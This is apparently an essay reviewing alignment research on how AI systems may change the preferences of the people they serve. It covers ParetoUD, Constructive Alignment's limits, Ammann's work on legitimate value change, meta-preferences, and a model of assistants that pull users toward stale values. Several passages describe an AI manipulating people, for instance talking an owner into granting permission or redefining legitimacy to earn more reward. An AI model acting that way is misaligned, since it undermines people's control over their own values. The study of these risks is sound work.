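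A language tutor could fare better under ParetoUD. Suppose a pupil gives each lesson 2 points as a beginner and 6 once fluent, and gives 0 to having no lesson at both stages. The pupil prefers lessons to inaction at both stages, so ParetoUD allows them even though they change the pupil. Carroll and colleagues' stricter constraint would forbid them, because it requires the person's reward function to develop just as it would without the system.

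But now suppose the tutor could also humiliate the pupil into hating languages, and that this pupil would give each lesson −1. Even if the tutor never does this, the pupil who hates languages is still reachable, so that −1 is enough for ParetoUD to rule out the lessons. As a system becomes able to change people in more ways, it has more possible selves to satisfy, so ParetoUD may allow it to do less.

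*Constructive Alignment* objects that inaction always passes, so the objective is likely to recommend it in real cases. The objection is slightly too strong, because the Pareto condition rejects inaction whenever another passing policy is better by some reward function and worse by none. Carroll and colleagues accept that such policies may be rare. If no action passes, they suggest that designers ask whether to build the system at all. This is reasonable advice for a system that spreads conspiracy theories, but it would also count against a personal trainer whose clients sometimes don't want to exercise.

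### Judging how the preference changed

Nora Ammann argues in *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* that the way human values change matters. Human values are malleable, and some changes in them are legitimate while others are not. AI systems are increasingly able to affect how these values change. Ammann concludes that designers must ensure their systems neither cause illegitimate changes nor prevent legitimate ones. Ammann's *The Value Change Problem (sequence)* extends both duties from individuals to society.

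The second duty counts against designs that seem safe when we consider only manipulation. A frozen preference model may prevent a legitimate change if it returns Bob to his starting opinions whenever he begins to doubt them. An assistant may do the same if it keeps scoring Alice's dinners as if she still ate meat.

Ammann's preliminary test of legitimacy is how far people determine the change themselves. This explains why a course Alice chose seems different from soothing she didn't notice. The test is less helpful with her original instruction to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. She gave that instruction freely, but its purpose was to stop her later self from deciding freely, so the test could support either self.

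Another approach is to ask people which changes they would accept. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) argues that a blanket ban on changing users' preferences would be wrong, because users often consent to such changes. A recommender should instead learn their meta-preferences, which are preferences about what to prefer. It could then help someone with an untidy house who longs to enjoy housework, but leave alone someone with an untidy house who dreads becoming a person who enjoys it.

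Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, add preferences about how one's preferences change, which they call preference-change preferences. An owner who wants to enjoy housework may still object if the assistant deceives them into enjoying it. On this account, learning and working on one's own character are acceptable ways to change preferences, but manipulation and induced addiction are not. One practical model is the "sludge audit" proposed by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, in which an organisation looks for mechanisms that change people's behaviour. Franklin and colleagues would have the organisation remove any that violate people's preference-change preferences.

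They also warn that a weak meta-preference should not automatically override a strong ordinary one. If someone vaguely wishes they liked opera but thoroughly enjoys pop music, a recommender shouldn't replace every pop song with opera because of that wish. The designer therefore has to compare how strong the two preferences are.

An assistant that needs its owner's permission may have a reason to talk the owner into giving it. Designers could record people's meta-preferences (their preferences about what they should want) beforehand and freeze them, but people change their minds about these too. Someone who once dreaded religious conversion may later seek it, and a frozen record would then block a change the person wants.

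### Limits in place of a target

Besides its limits on inner conflict and on dissatisfaction in hindsight, *Constructive Alignment* sets three others on what a system may do while it tries to improve a person's life:

- Bounded influence: the person's preferences must stay close enough to those they would have had under a baseline policy.
- Epistemic integrity: the system must not be expected to increase factual errors in the beliefs that shape the person's preferences.
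- Empowerment under uncertainty: the less sure the system is of what the person wants, the more it should keep their options open.

The epistemic limit distinguishes Bob's case from Diana's, which no formula could do from their scores and transitions alone. Conspiracy theories make Bob's beliefs less accurate, while a nudge to exercise need not mislead Diana. Someone has to decide what counts as an error. The paper applies the limit only to matters of fact and advises caution where there is little evidence. The limit wouldn't protect Alice from an assistant that soothed her with true but selective reassurance.

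The empowerment limit suits the holiday case, in which Alice had no settled preference between the sea and the mountains. An assistant that recognised this would keep both trips available for as long as it could. It would have to notice its own uncertainty, which the direct learner in that example failed to do.

Bounded influence is the most precisely defined limit and the hardest to get right. At each step, the designer measures the distance between the person's expected preferences under the system and under the baseline. Each distance must stay within a maximum, and their sum must stay within a budget. If music lessons keep a pupil's tastes one unit from the baseline for 50 steps, they use 50 units of the budget. A craving that shifts tastes by five units for two steps uses only 10. The budget therefore restricts lasting education more than brief temptation, unless the baseline already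 includes some teaching. *Constructive Alignment* suggests a human tutor as the baseline for educational systems.

The formula also compares averages, so a system that chose at random between pushing Alice towards one political party and pushing her equally hard towards the opposite one could leave her expected preferences unchanged and use none of the budget. This would count as influence under Carroll and colleagues' definition, which compares probabilities.

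Within these limits, the system maximises an estimate of the person's "true experienced well-being" over the whole interaction. *Constructive Alignment* drops fixed preferences, but nobody can observe well-being directly, so designers again need assumptions that connect it to what people say and do. The limits reduce the harm a bad estimate can do, but the paper doesn't settle their thresholds or which baseline to use. It also acknowledges that a no-intervention baseline is inadequate when a person's existing course involves addiction, discrimination or violence.

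### When the surrounding norms change

*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* models an assistant that pulls a person towards its estimate of their values. In this model, the pull makes the person lag further behind changing circumstances. The paper also proves that, when circumstances change at a steady rate, the combined error of the person and the assistant rises with the strength of the pull, so any fixed strength above zero adds error.

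The researchers also simulated 1,000 pairs of users and assistants after a sudden change in circumstances. Users under a weak pull fell far behind and then recovered quickly, while those under a pull five times as strong stayed behind. The second group kept using their assistants because, in the simulation, trust depends on how well an assistant matches its user, and the two were out of date together. A close match between a person and an assistant's model of them is therefore weak evidence that the assistant is serving them well.

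The proposed remedy is adaptive alignment, in which the assistant's pull on the user weakens as the user gets further out of step with circumstances and returns once the user has caught up. In simulations, this let users adapt. But unless the assistant's estimate also updated faster, it stayed near the old values, and the assistant later pulled the user back towards them.

An assistant would need to tell how far its user's values are from those that suit present circumstances. The model uses this distance directly, but real assistants could only approximate it. The model also assumes that the values that suit present circumstances are the right ones to move towards. The paper acknowledges that the model cannot distinguish adaptive change from harmful change, such as the erosion of human rights protections, and that a strong pull towards past values could protect people when change is harmful.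 If everyone around Bob came to believe conspiracy theories and rewarded him for agreeing, adaptive alignment would weaken the pull towards his past values while he was still sceptical and most needed it.

### Is a standard of legitimacy another fixed value?

A defender of fixed values can argue that these proposals still need one, because designers who permit only legitimate changes need a fixed standard of legitimacy. If the agent could influence that standard, it could get more reward by making manipulation count as legitimate. But people disagree about legitimacy, change their minds about it, and answer differently depending on how someone asks. All the doubts about a fixed value for Alice's dinners therefore also apply to a fixed value for how her tastes may change.

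One reply is that a standard of legitimacy can leave far more questions open than a reward function does. A rule against deceiving Alice, for example, still lets her decide what to eat, and people who disagree about food, religion and politics can share it. The people who write the rule can also publish it and defend it as their own decision, so it need not be a hidden fact about Alice. *Constructive Alignment* presents the limits it sets as normative choices of this kind.

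This answers the objection that the proposals need a definite, fixed value inside the person. Designers still need something the agent cannot influence, and a public rule has its own dangers. In the model of evolving norms, adding a fixed set of values written by an AI developer pulled different communities towards the same values, even when the communities had little social influence on one another. The model concerns values as a whole, so a narrow rule against deception might have a smaller effect.

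The critics can also let people revise the standard through a slow procedure, such as legislation. This makes influence harder, but the people who take part may use assistants too. In one version of the model, social conditions partly follow what people value, and outside pressure alone would move those conditions at speed v. The actual speed is

v / (1 + (κ/w)(1 + α/λ)),

where κ is how quickly institutions respond to the public, w is how quickly people learn from experience, α is the assistants' pull and λ is how fast they learn. If κ equals w, society moves at half of v without assistants, at a third when the pull equals the learning rate, and at a seventh when the pull is five times as strong. The institutions that revise the standard could slow down in the same way, even if no assistant had an incentive to influence the revision.
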